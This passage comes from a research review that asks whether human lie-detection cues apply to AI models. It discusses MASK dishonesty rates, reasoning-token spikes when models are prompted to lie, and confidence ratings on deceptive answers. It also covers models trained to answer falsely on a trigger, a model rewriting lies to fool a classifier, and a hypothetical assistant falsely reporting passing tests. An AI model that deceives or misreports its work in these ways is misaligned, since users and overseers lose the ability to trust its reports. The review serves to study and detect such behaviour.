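Measured dishonesty can also depend on whether the scoring rules count role-play as lying. A model that writes a moon-landing conspiracy theory on request might be counted as lying under one rule but not another. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5, on a version of MASK that does not count obvious role-play as lying. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post about the company's safety policy, quotes a rate of 71.9% for an earlier coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The models differ, so the new rule may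 explain only part of the gap. Scores are safest to compare when the same group has tested both models with the same version of MASK.

Definitions of deception also affect how models behave. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company uses a language model to rate the severity of undesirable behaviour, and reduces the reward for outputs that show it. Deception is one of the behaviours xAI assesses. If the judging model doesn't flag a kind of misleading output, this training won't discourage it.

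### Why the hotel reviews don't isolate deception

Some researchers avoid the question of belief by choosing statements that must be false when an AI model makes them. Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023), in *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, compared hotel reviews by ChatGPT with honest and deliberately false reviews by people. ChatGPT has never stayed in a hotel, so they call its reviews inherently deceptive. Across 1,200 reviews, the AI text was more analytic, emotional and descriptive than the human text, and harder to read.

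These differences don't show how false AI text differs from true AI text, because the study had no truthful AI reviews. It had only truthful human reviews, false human reviews and false AI reviews. When an AI review differs from an honest guest's review, the cause could be that it is false or that a machine wrote it. The researchers could classify text as human or AI with 66% to 86% accuracy, but that is their accuracy at identifying the author, not at detecting lies. They also found the same pattern in 900 news headlines. Headlines don't describe the writer's own experience, so authorship looks like the better explanation.

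A follow-up study, *I Slept Like a Baby* (Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023), supports this reading. It used software to estimate 13 traits of the apparent writer, such as age, personality and empathy, from 400 reviews of each kind, all about the same 20 Chicago hotels. Honest and lying humans differed significantly only in empathy. ChatGPT's reviews were less varied than those of either human group on most traits, and they scored higher on openness, emotional stability and empathy. The human lies were closer to the human truths than to the AI reviews, the opposite of what we would expect if falsity were the main cause.

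To separate the effect of deception from that of AI authorship, researchers would need a set of true AI reviews, which they could create by, for example, having the model write up a real guest's notes. Without such a set, a reader trained to spot "deceptive" AI reviews may have learned only to spot AI writing, and would then reject accurate AI text as well.

The person who instructs a model may not be the person it misleads. The researchers who asked for the reviews knew that no stay had taken place, but a traveller reading one on a booking site would not know that. In some MASK scenarios, the output could also deceive someone outside the conversation.

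### What users call deceptive

Ordinary users apply the word "deceptive" more broadly than it is defined in MASK. Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and the US who had already said that they had encountered deceptive responses. Participants most often reported oversimplified answers (54%), followed by outdated information (42%). The other categories were inaccurate, misleading and fabricated answers. About half of the participants had encountered deceptive responses when asking about research.

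Few of the outputs described in these complaints would count as lies. An outdated answer is usually an honest error, and an oversimplified one may contain no false statement. The survey cannot show how common deception is, because it excluded people who had never noticed any. The researchers also supplied the categories, so the answers may partly reflect the wording of the questions.

When asked who was responsible, 50% of participants named ChatGPT's designers, 21% named ChatGPT itself and 10% named its users. Most participants therefore called an output deceptive without holding ChatGPT responsible. After the experience, 54% kept using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Only 9% said they always checked its answers.

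Anyone who asks people to find "deceptive" AI answers should tell them exactly what counts as deceptive. Without a definition, one judge may flag only apparent lies while another flags every careless summary, and their scores will not be comparable.

### A judge who catches errors but misses lies

In a hypothetical example, a judge reviews 100 AI outputs, of which 10 are false statements that count as lies under the MASK test, 20 are honest errors and 70 are true. The judge flags 2 of the lies, 10 of the errors and none of the true statements. All 12 flags are correct if the judge is meant to detect false statements, but only 2 are correct if it is meant to detect lies.

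| | Counting all falsehoods | Counting only lies |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs to catch | 30 | 10 |
| Caught | 12 | 2 |
| Share caught | 40% | 20% |
| Share of the judge's 12 flags that are right | 100% | 17% |
| Outputs classified correctly | 82% | 82% |
| Classified correctly by someone who flags nothing | 70% | 90% |

The judge classifies 82% of outputs correctly whether it is scored on detecting falsehoods or on detecting lies, but it catches twice as large a share of the falsehoods. However, the last row shows that the judge is better than someone who accepts every output at detecting falsehoods and worse at detecting lies, because 10 of its 12 flags fall on honest errors.

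A functional definition of deception would give another result. Suppose training had reinforced 10 of the 20 wrong answers because people believed them, and the judge flagged 4 of those 10. If the 10 lies also count, there are 20 deceptive outputs, and the judge caught 6 of them, or 30%.

Only the 20% can be compared with the human result of 47% of lies caught, because the human experiments included lies and truths but no honest errors. Even so, a difference in the threshold for flagging could account for much of the gap, since the human judges also flagged 39% of truthful statements and this judge flagged none.

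### Which findings need intent

Findings about concealment, such as the slight rise in the pitch of a liar's voice, apply only if the sender has something to conceal. A model that has misread a log is not concealing anything, and neither is one that fills a report with whatever such reports usually contain. These findings could apply at most to lies in the MASK sense, where a model contradicts its own belief. Even then, someone would have to show that doing so affects the model in a way that can be detected in its output.

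Findings about whether people believe what they are told apply regardless of intent, because they concern the judge. Someone who accepts a false report that "All 40 tests passed" holds the same false belief whether the sentence was a lie, a misreading or a product of training. The truth bias can therefore apply to all four kinds of false output. Zhan and colleagues make the same connection when they compare banal deception to truth-default theory's claim that people believe others by default.

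The judge's beliefs about intent may still affect whether they suspect deception. In truth-default theory, people can become suspicious when they see that the sender has a motive to deceive. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a tool without motives may lack that reason for suspicion, even when training has given the model a tendency to mislead.

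## Whether AI output shows signs of emotion, leakage or mental effort

Cue theories give three main reasons why liars might behave differently from people telling the truth. Lying may stir up emotion, liars may fail to hide what they feel or know, and lying may take more mental effort. All three depend on the liar's inner state, so the human findings apply to a model only if it has internal states that function in the same way.

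### Emotional arousal

According to the arousal account, liars feel fear, guilt or excitement, and their bodies react. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues) describes an early test based on this idea, used in China around 1000 BC, in which suspects had to chew dried rice and spit it out. Fear reduces saliva, so a suspect who struggled to do this seemed more likely to be lying.

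Honest people also get nervous, especially when they think nobody believes them. According to the Paul Ekman Group's *How the Voice Can Betray Lies*, a raised pitch may express fear, anger or excitement and does not show deceit by itself. Police forces in North America have used software meant to detect lies from stress in the voice, but Suchotzki and colleagues note that it seems to do no better than chance.

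The measured effects are small, as the earlier table of cues shows. The 2003 meta-analysis found a larger difference in vocal pitch (0.59 standard deviations) in studies that gave senders a strong motive to succeed, and no difference in the others. A judge who relied on pitch alone, with an ideal cut-off, would be right about 54% of the time overall and 62% with motivated senders. Even these figures may be too high, because simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* show that publication bias and small studies may have greatly inflated many published estimates.

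A language model has no heart rate, sweat glands or vocal cords. It can write in an anxious tone, but it learned that tone from human writing and may use it in true and false answers alike. Even if researchers found an internal state that worked like fear, a reader would see only the text. Researchers would have to show that this state changed the wording of lies more than the wording of true statements before a reader could use it to detect lies.

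Losing these cues reduces a judge's accuracy less than people often assume. Bond and DePaulo found that judges did about as well with transcripts, which omit pitch, pace and tremor, as with sound recordings. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer also avoids the common mistake of taking an honest person's nerves for a sign of lying.

### What a synthetic voice can convey

In many voice assistants, a language model writes the answer and a separate speech program reads it aloud. The speech program receives the text, sometimes with instructions about style, but no information about whether the text is true. It can sound warm, hurried or nervous, but it will read "All 40 tests passed" the same way whether or not they did.

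Other systems use a single network to work out the answer and generate the sound. Their voice could in principle vary with the truth of the answer, but researchers would have to measure whether it does. The human findings on pitch can't be used to predict this, because a network has no body that could become tense.

A synthetic voice may still affect whether people believe what they hear. In lens model terms, a confident tone can influence the judge's verdict without indicating deception. The pause before the voice starts is a more promising cue because it depends partly on how much text the model generated before answering.

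### Leakage

Leakage theory adds to the arousal account the idea that liars try to control themselves. In 1969 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed that liars' involuntary reactions escape through their movements, particularly of the hands, legs and feet. *Unobtrusive Deception Detection* explains that nervous people may unintentionally tap their feet or touch their faces to relieve tension. The theory therefore requires that the liar has something to hide and controls some behaviour poorly.

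Evidence that liars leak emotion is weak. Hartwig and Bond found in 2014 that cues predict deception about equally well whether or not strong emotion is involved. Graham concludes in *Deception detection research* that research has refuted the popular belief that liars give themselves away through visible signs.

Promising results can also disappear when researchers test them on new cases. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* describes work by the researcher ten Brinke on public appeals by possible murderers. In earlier cases, raised eyebrows, smiles, fewer words and tentative language had together separated deceptive appeals from honest ones with 90% accuracy, but these signs did not work when she tried them on new cases.

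A model's written answer has no counterpart to a liar's restless foot. The same process generates every word, so no part of the answer is obviously harder to control than the rest. The closest parallel is in the reasoning tokens. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1 identified a claim about a faked moon landing as false in its reasoning, then wrote the claim in its answer anyway. This resembles leakage because the reasoning contains information that the answer leaves out. But the model was following an instruction and may not have been hiding anything. Many users also never see the reasoning.

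A model's internal activity might also reveal concealed knowledge. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers that used this activity to recognise deceptive answers, and the classifiers performed well. However, the researchers found no evidence that the same signal was active while the model was writing those answers. If the signal is absent at that point, the answer cannot leak it, but the classifiers may also have missed it.

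### Mental effort in people

The cognitive load account has much better support. A liar usually has to recall the truth, hold it back and make up something plausible, while avoiding contradictions and watching whether the listener seems convinced. In brain imaging studies, lying increases activity in regions also used for complex tasks, and no region is consistently more active when people tell the truth.

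Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 computer-based experiments covering 3,307 participants. In a common design, the Sheffield Lie Test, the same person answers the same questions truthfully or falsely depending on a signal such as the colour of the text. In the 90 studies with usable averages, lies took 115 milliseconds longer on average. The standardised difference was 1.26, or 1.05 after correcting for results that probably went unpublished. In *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying*, Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues also found that truthful answers were consistently faster across 21 studies, 11 of them unpublished.

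The figure of 1.05 is on a different scale from the figures for nervousness and pitch. It compares each person's lies with the same person's truthful answers, which removes the large differences in speed between people. Where studies did not report the correlation between the two sets of response times, Suchotzki and colleagues assumed 0.88 for most designs. With that correlation and equal spread in both sets, 1.05 converts to about 0.51 on the scale used for nervousness and pitch, which is still larger than the effect for any cue in the earlier table.

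The delay is hard to use outside the laboratory. In ordinary interviews, liars hesitated no longer than truth-tellers. Suchotzki and colleagues point out that interviewers often used stopwatches, recorded few answers and did not ask people to respond quickly. The computer tests measured times precisely and averaged at least 20 answers of each kind. People can also defeat the tests. In 17 studies that taught participants how, the difference shrank to 0.13, which is not reliably different from zero.

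The account also has exceptions. Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger (2017) found that liars in a more realistic scenario answered faster on the questions that required a lie. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) reports mixed evidence on whether people's first impulse is to lie or to be honest when a lie would benefit them. *Memory-Based Deception Detection* notes that most response-time studies tell participants when to lie, so these studies cannot settle the question.

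How much effort a lie takes may also depend on how strongly the truth comes to mind. *Suppressing the truth as a mechanism of deception* (2015) examined how the delay from lying changed between people's fastest and slowest answers. The delay normally grows as answers get slower, but it levelled off in people with good self-control, as expected if they were successfully holding back the truth. One theory that Suchotzki and colleagues discuss predicts that lying gets easier with rehearsal, which matters for AI because training a model to give a false answer is a kind of rehearsal.

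### Counting reasoning tokens

A language model uses roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a false word takes no longer to generate than a true one. But a reasoning model can generate more tokens before it answers. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models generate more of these tokens when they lie.

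They wrote 210 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Some questions required applying a rule, some concerned facts about the world, and some asked what a person ought to do. They covered both moral and non-moral topics. Three models answered every question in three roles:

- a truth-teller, "someone who always says what is actually true"
- a liar, "someone who always says what is actually false"
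- a "bullshitter", who speaks without regard for whether a statement is true or false

The models had to think step by step and then answer with a single letter, with no memory of earlier questions. The researchers repeated the set of questions many times and got between 6,930 and 11,970 usable answers for two of the models and 12,600 for the third. As truth-tellers, the models chose the correct option at least 99.9% of the time, and as liars they chose a false one 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers left out answers that didn't match the model's role.

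All three models used the fewest reasoning tokens when they told the truth.

| Result | Gemma-4-e4b | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen-3.5-9b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers compared with lies | 10.3% fewer tokens | 50.9% fewer | 68.0% fewer |
| Truthful answers compared with indifferent ones | 9.4% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 75.3% fewer |
| Indifferent answers compared with lies | No significant difference | No significant difference | 29.4% more |
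| Correct answers in the indifferent role | 11.9% | 76.1% | 41.2% |

GPT-OSS used about twice as many reasoning tokens when lying as when telling the truth, and Qwen used about three times as many. The figure for Gemma understates the difference because it covers only answers for which Gemma reasoned, and Gemma skipped reasoning in 28.4% of its truthful answers but only 5.8% of its lies.

The pattern held for almost every type of question. The exception was Gemma on questions of fact, where its lies and truthful answers showed no significant difference in tokens. On questions about applying a rule, its lies took 22.7% more tokens than its truthful answers. Morales and colleagues suggest that the factual questions needed too little reasoning to reveal a difference.

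### Are the extra tokens a sign of lying?

Morales and colleagues also expected the models to use the fewest tokens in the indifferent role, because a speaker who doesn't care about the truth has no need to work it out or hold it back. Instead, the models used about as many as when lying, and Qwen used more. This weakens the comparison with human mental effort but doesn't refute it, because the instruction often failed to make the models indifferent. In this role, GPT-OSS chose the correct option 76.1% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

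Some of the models' reasoning looks like the human account. GPT-OSS identified the correct option, ruled it out and then picked one of the others. Qwen sometimes looked for the most plausible-sounding false answer. But these are individual examples, and Morales and colleagues did not count how often such steps occurred.

Other explanations also fit the results. Each question had one correct option and three false ones, so a liar had to choose between options and a truth-teller did not. The roles were also confusing. Qwen used tokens to work out whether a liar should simply choose a false option, and GPT-OSS's output included the observation that thinking carefully conflicts with ignoring the truth. Developers also train these models to be honest, and Qwen's reasoning included the possibility that the role was a test of whether it would break its safety guidelines.

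A different control could help separate these explanations. For instance, researchers could ask a model to answer in an openly agreed code, giving the letter that follows the correct one. The model would have to find the right answer and avoid stating it directly, but it would not be deceiving anyone. If this took as many tokens as lying, the token count would reflect the awkwardness of the task rather than deception.

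It is also unclear whether the result applies to models that mislead people without being told to. A model that learned in training to give a false answer may not retrieve the truth, and so have nothing to suppress. Morales and colleagues cite one study as contrary evidence. In it, Taylor and Bergen found longer reasoning in four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, when the models misrepresented their own actions without being told to. That analysis was not planned in advance, but it suggests that role-play may not be the whole explanation.

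### What a user can see

Someone who reads only the final answer sees none of this. In the experiment, that answer was a single letter, no matter how many tokens came before it. Software developers sometimes have more information. As of September 2026, for example, OpenAI's API reported the number of reasoning tokens but not the raw reasoning.

An ordinary user might notice a longer wait. When Morales and colleagues ran models on their own computers, response time was almost perfectly correlated with the number of reasoning tokens (0.97 or higher). The correlation was 0.78 for GPT-OSS, which they used over the internet. They also cite an earlier study of GPT-4o that found a correlation of 0.37.

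Token counts and response times mean little without a comparison. Models also generate more tokens on harder problems, so a long pause may only mean that the question was difficult. Suchotzki and colleagues note that no human response is unique to lying either, and that a tester always needs a suitable baseline. Morales and colleagues had a baseline because each model answered the same questions truthfully and falsely, but a user normally gets one answer and doesn't know whether it is truthful. Morales and colleagues did not test whether token counts can identify individual lies. Two of their three models were small, and all three ran in compressed form, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the leading commercial models.

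### Confident answers that the model itself rates as false

People who lie sound slightly less certain than truth-tellers. The natural explanation is that liars don't believe what they are saying and some of that doubt comes through. Asad and colleagues tested something similar in AI models by separating two kinds of confidence. *Belief* is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. *Commitment* is its rating of how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. Both are self-reports on a scale from 0 to 1, so they do not directly measure the model's internal representations.

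The main comparison used scenarios from MASK and a similar test called DeceptionBench. These scenarios put models under pressure without telling them to lie. Another AI model read each answer and its reasoning and flagged attempts to mislead. Its labels mostly matched those of human annotators, but they matched those of three other AI judges on only 70% to 82% of a sample.

| Model and test | Belief, deceptive answers | Belief, other answers | Commitment, deceptive answers | Commitment, other answers |
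|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Belief was much lower for the deceptive answers, but commitment fell far less. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, produced too few deceptive answers for a firm comparison, and it generally rated them as likely to be true.

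Readers see neither rating, so they have to judge the model's confidence by how the answer sounds. Student annotators rated how confident 231 answers sounded, and their ratings rose only modestly with the model's reported commitment (a correlation of 0.32). On a ten-point scale, answers that they judged deceptive averaged 7.44 and the others 7.85. The difference is in the same direction as in people, but Asad and colleagues describe the two groups of answers as similar. The annotators had also read the model's reasoning, which helped them recognise deception that an ordinary reader might miss.

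An instruction can remove whatever signal there is. When Asad and colleagues told models to give a false answer with maximum certainty, instead of just making it appear honest, commitment rose in all nine comparisons and belief barely changed. Under the maximum-certainty instruction, Qwen reported more commitment to its answers on DeceptionBench and MASK than when it was not told to lie, which reverses the human pattern. The other two models showed no clear reversal.

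Training had a similar effect without any mention of confidence. The researchers trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices. In the DeceptionBench cases where both the original and the retrained model answered deceptively, the share of answers with very high commitment rose from 5% to 40%. Average belief across all the answers stayed the same.

This matters because confident answers may be more persuasive. Annotators compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same question and said which was more likely to influence them. They chose the one with higher reported commitment in 37 of 47 cases. However, one answer in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from the retrained version, so other differences between them may have affected the choice.

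Someone who can question the model may learn more by asking how likely its answer is to be correct. In a fresh conversation that contained only the question and the answer, Qwen and GLM rated their deceptive answers between 0.16 and 0.56 on average, and their other answers between 0.77 and 0.81. A low rating is a good reason to check the answer, but it doesn't prove deception, since a model may also rate an honest guess low.

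A high belief rating is less reassuring. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant detail, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. In one of them, neither belief nor commitment distinguished false answers from true ones better than chance.

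## Whether verbal signs of lying carry over to AI text

Findings about what liars say look easier to apply to AI than findings about how liars behave, because an AI model's written answer has content but no face or voice. Content is also better evidence than behaviour when people lie. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) notes that content can prove a lie by contradicting a known fact.

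Two theories, reality monitoring and the verifiability approach, explain why truthful accounts tend to contain more detail than lies. Each makes an assumption about the sender that may not hold for a model.

### Reality monitoring

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued that memories of real events differ from memories of imagined ones. People experience a real event through their senses, at a particular time and place, so their accounts of it tend to contain sensory details (sights, smells) and contextual details (where people stood, what happened first). An imagined event comes from a person's own thinking, so an account of it contains more traces of reasoning ("it was winter, so I must have worn a coat").

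Lie detection researchers treat lies as accounts of imagined events. They rate a statement for several kinds of detail and add up the ratings. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which truth-tellers' total scores were 0.55 standard deviations higher than liars'. The differences for single kinds of detail were smaller, ranging from 0.25 for spatial details to 0.51 for details of time.

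The theory is incomplete, though. Nahari and Nisin (2019) point out in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* that it concerns where a memory comes from and doesn't account for the intention to deceive. Liars often add false sensory details because they know that detail sounds honest.

Liars can also withhold details that they remember. In one experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, truth-tellers and liars carried out the same mission and then told an interviewer what they had done. The liars only had to lie about the reason for the mission, which the interviewer never asked about, so they could have answered truthfully throughout. They still gave fewer details than the truth-tellers.

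### The verifiability approach

The verifiability approach explains this reluctance. Liars want to give details to seem honest, but they know an investigator might check them. Nahari and Nisin call this the liar's dilemma. One solution is to give details that nobody can check. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* gives the example of a burglary suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen, which is much harder to check than a claim that she was on the number 25 bus.

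The evidence supports only part of this account. A meta-analysis of 28 comparisons found that truth-tellers give more checkable details than liars, but liars don't give more uncheckable ones. In interviews reported in *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception*, truth-tellers named an average of 6.09 checkable sources and liars named 2.66, but the difference is usually much smaller. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, estimate that checkable detail alone classifies 59.7% of statements correctly as true or deceptive.

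Whether a detail can be checked often depends on its context. If a witness says only that a dog barked, nobody can check it, but if the witness adds the street and the time, an investigator can ask the neighbours. Nahari and Nisin suggest that liars therefore prefer to give sensory details without a time or place, and to mention "a friend" rather than a named person. They offered these as ideas for research and had not yet tested them.

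### What these theories assume about the sender

Reality monitoring assumes that true and false accounts come from different sources. When a chatbot describes a childhood holiday, none of the description comes from memory, and the model generates the accurate parts in the same way as the inaccurate ones. It can easily add details such as the smell of the sea and the hotel room number. For example, ChatGPT's invented hotel reviews were more descriptive than reviews written by people, including honest guests.

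AI agents that run programs are a partial exception, because they usually receive the result as text. An agent that reports the result truthfully can copy the error message or running time from that text, while one that reports it falsely has to get these details from somewhere else. This resembles the difference between remembering and imagining, but it may not show in the wording, since a model can write an invented running time as easily as a real one.

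The verifiability approach assumes that liars know which details are false and fear that someone will check them. There is no reason to expect a model to avoid checkable details when its false statements are mistakes or are produced without regard for the truth. It may invent a reference with an author, year and page number, details that a careful human liar would leave out. Training could still lead a model to avoid such details if the people rating its answers penalized only the false claims they could check.

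Neither theory, then, gives a reason to expect truthful AI output to be more detailed than deceptive output. Detail might be unrelated to honesty, or deceptive output might be more detailed. For example, if one model admits that it doesn't know the date of a meeting and another makes up a date and time, the more detailed answer is the false one.

### How well text reveals human lies

Text is limited evidence of lying, even when the liar is human. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research on *classifiers*, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort statements into truths and lies. The 3,653 classifiers averaged 74.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is far above the 54% that people achieve without such training.

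Loconte and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of lie detection from words has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, mainly because very different methods give similar results. They cite an accuracy of about 70% for trained people who rate statements by hand, using reality monitoring or a similar checklist, and 71% for interviews that make lying mentally harder. Large language models did 1.2 percentage points worse than simple statistical models, though researchers mostly used them without training them for the task.

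The methods agree less than they appear to. Loconte and colleagues obtained the 59.7% for checkable detail by converting a standardised difference into a percentage. The same conversion turns the difference of 0.55 for reality monitoring into about 61%, well short of 70%. They also note that researchers often tested hand-rating methods on the same statements they had used to develop them, which inflates accuracy. The 74.4% is an average, so it doesn't rule out a better method.

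The classifiers' reported accuracy may also overstate how well they would work in practice. Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points when researchers tested classifiers on a different dataset. Only about one report in eight used fully verifiable statements. A quarter used a set of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a classifier could score well just by identifying where a review came from.

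Most of this research also concerns complete fabrications, although people usually mix lies with truth. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, asked 1,042 people to write a true account of something that had happened to them and a version altered for some advantage, such as getting a job. The typical deceptive account was about two-thirds true, and its false parts drew largely on the writer's own experiences. A language model trained for the task told the two kinds of account apart with 64% accuracy. A misleading AI report may likewise contain one false claim among many accurate ones.

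In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) pose a more serious challenge. They collected arguments about factual questions, such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps. In two of their three collections, each person chose a claim they strongly believed, then wrote one text supporting it and another supporting the opposite. A text counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, even if it was factually correct.

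None of the usual verbal cues had a statistically significant link to deception in any of the three collections. Classifiers also performed close to chance, although one type scored nearly 0.8 on an older set of opinions, where guessing would score about 0.5. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that earlier successes came largely from quirks in how researchers collected their data.

This doesn't show that lies never leave traces in text. The writers had little at stake, and they were arguing rather than describing an event, so reality monitoring gives little reason to expect a difference. But chatbots also often explain and argue, so these texts resemble many AI answers more closely than a witness's account does.

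None of these accuracy figures applies directly to AI output. Loconte and colleagues excluded deception by language models from their review, and the other two studies used statements by people.

### An experiment on rewriting truths and lies

A study from October 2026 comes closer to the question, because it measured what happens to signs of lying when a language model rewrites a person's account. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, asked people and a model to fool a lie-detecting classifier. The experiment had four steps:

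1. The researchers trained the classifier on 4,542 short accounts by people. In the true accounts, the writers described memorable events from their own lives. In the "lies", other people had invented stories based on summaries of those events. The classifier labelled 78% of a further 505 accounts correctly.
2. From these 505, they selected 262 accounts that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence.
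3. They asked people and Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, to rewrite an account so that the classifier would give the opposite verdict. The rewrite had to keep the meaning, sound natural and stay within 20 words of the original length. The rewriters had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one.
4. A separate group of people rated how well the rewrites matched a summary of the original. The researchers removed the 70 human rewrites with the lowest ratings. They also excluded people who had failed attention checks and any set of model attempts that contained a rewrite that was too short.

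The final analysis covered 223 people, who worked on one account each, and 278 sequences of attempts by the model.

| Task | Success rate, people | Success rate, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth pass as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People were about equally good at making lies pass as true and truths pass as lies. Llama succeeded with most lies but only 5 of 118 truths, despite having up to ten attempts and feedback on each. The researchers chose Llama because it was the most effective of three models. The other two, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, also lowered the classifier's confidence more for lies than for truths, although the gap was smaller for Qwen.

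Llama could often get lies past the classifier without trying to. Pfründer and colleagues asked it simply to paraphrase the accounts, in a prompt that didn't mention lies or a classifier, and after one paraphrase 35.4% of the lies passed as true. When Llama was trying to fool the classifier, its first attempt succeeded with 53.8% of the lies.

The rewriting itself seems to have pushed the accounts towards a verdict of "truthful". After plain paraphrasing, the classifier's confidence fell by an average of 32 percentage points for lies but only 1 point for truths. Some of the fall could be a statistical artefact, because the researchers chose accounts on which the classifier was very confident, and almost any change to such an account is likely to lower that confidence. But this should affect truths as well as lies.

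### Why the model's prose looked truthful

When people wanted a lie to seem true, they raised its score on an automatic measure of reality monitoring and used fewer words about thinking. When they wanted a truth to seem false, they did the opposite. Llama raised the score and used fewer words about thinking in both cases, so its text showed the same general signs of truthfulness even when it was trying to make a truth seem false.

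Those signs had little to do with real experience. The automatic measure adds up the percentages of sensory, contextual and emotional words in a text and subtracts the percentage of words about thinking. These are the average changes in Llama's rewrites:

- Sensory words rose by 0.59 percentage points.
- Contextual words fell by 2.05 points.
- Words about thinking fell by 1.77 points, which raises the score.
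- The total score rose by 2.39 points.

The first three changes add only 0.31 points to the score (0.59 − 2.05 + 1.77), so emotional words must account for the remaining 2.08. The rewrites also used less concrete language and mentioned fewer specific times and quantities. Llama's text therefore scored higher on reality monitoring even though it lost much of the detail that the theory associates with real events.

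One of the accounts, which the classifier labeled a lie, described a breakfast with the writer's niece. Llama left out what time the writer had picked her up and added a remark about creating lasting memories. The classifier's confidence that the account was a lie fell from 84% to 50%.

Pfründer and colleagues suggest that language models haven't learned how deceptive writing differs from truthful writing, perhaps because developers train them to be helpful and honest. Llama may also have been unable to set aside its usual polished style, which this classifier happened to associate with truth. That style was clearly distinctive, since a simple statistical model in a separate test distinguished all of Llama's rewrites from the originals but was only 70% accurate on the human rewrites. Because the researchers gave Llama no examples of deceptive writing to imitate, the experiment can't show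 whether it didn't know how such writing differs or just didn't use that knowledge.

The result applies more narrowly to deceptive AI output than the percentages might suggest. People wrote all the original lies, so the experiment shows what can happen when someone uses a model to rewrite a false story, not how a model writes when it misleads someone on its own. Even the original "lies" were stories people invented on request, in a project about memory and imagination.

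The rewrites were also judged by a classifier rather than by people. On four other sets of human truths and lies, the same classifier was right only 51% to 59% of the time. Its "truthful" label may therefore mean little more than that an account resembles the true accounts in its training data. Human readers might react differently to Llama's polished prose, and might even find it less believable than the original.

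Still, the experiment is a good reason not to use a lie detector trained on human statements to judge AI text. Such a tool, or a checklist based on the same cues, could label an answer truthful because of the model's normal style.

### Detail as a sign of honesty and as something to check

A judge can treat detail as a sign that a claim is true or use it to check the claim. Suppose a coding assistant reports, "All 40 tests passed in 12.4 seconds. The output is in results.log." One judge finds the report more believable because it gives an exact time and a file name. Another opens the file, which the testing program wrote, and sees that three tests failed.

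The first judge treats detail as a sign of honesty. This can work with people, because liars who fear a check tend to leave out checkable details, even if nobody checks them. In experiments by Verschuere and colleagues, people judged human statements more accurately when advised to rely on detail alone. A model may not fear a check, and it can invent the time and the file name without running any tests. The same advice could therefore make people worse at judging AI output.

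The second judge's method requires only a detail specific enough to check and a reliable record to compare it with, so it doesn't depend on the model's memory, fears or intentions. A log the assistant wrote itself would be much weaker evidence, because it could repeat the same false claim.

Checkable details help this judge by providing more chances to find a mistake. Imagine a misleading report in which one-third of the checkable details are false, roughly the share of false content in Loconte and Kleinberg's deceptive accounts. If the judge checks *n* details at random and each has the same independent chance of being false, the probability of finding at least one false detail is:

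1 − (2/3)ⁿ

That is 33% for one check, 70% for three and 87% for five. With no checks it is zero, however detailed the report is.

Random checks work less well when a report is almost entirely true. If only one of 40 details is false, five random checks will find it 12.5% of the time. A model can also produce details much faster than a person can check them, so one false claim in a long report may go unnoticed among dozens of accurate ones. It makes more sense to start with the claim the decision depends on. If that claim is too vague to check, the judge can ask for the file, source or command behind it and inspect that.

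## How people perform when they judge deceptive AI

Readers can miss usable signs of deception in AI output, so studying the text alone cannot show how well people judge it. In some recent experiments, people try to pick out a deceptive model or transcript, much as judges try to pick out lies in the standard lie-detection experiment. Others measure whether people believe a deceptive model's claims, which is closer to ordinary chatbot use.

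### A game with one deceptive chatbot

Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, describe a detective game that visitors to an Italian science festival played over three days. Each player read a short case file, for instance about an offensive email from the festival's own account, and then questioned two AI agents. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The game had three steps:

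1. The software randomly gave one agent a truthful role and the other a deceptive one. The truthful agent's instructions forbade lying. The deceptive agent's instructions allowed lies but did not require them.
2. The player typed up to four questions to each agent, in any order. Neither agent saw the other's conversation.
3. The player chose which agent to "shut off", and the game revealed the roles.

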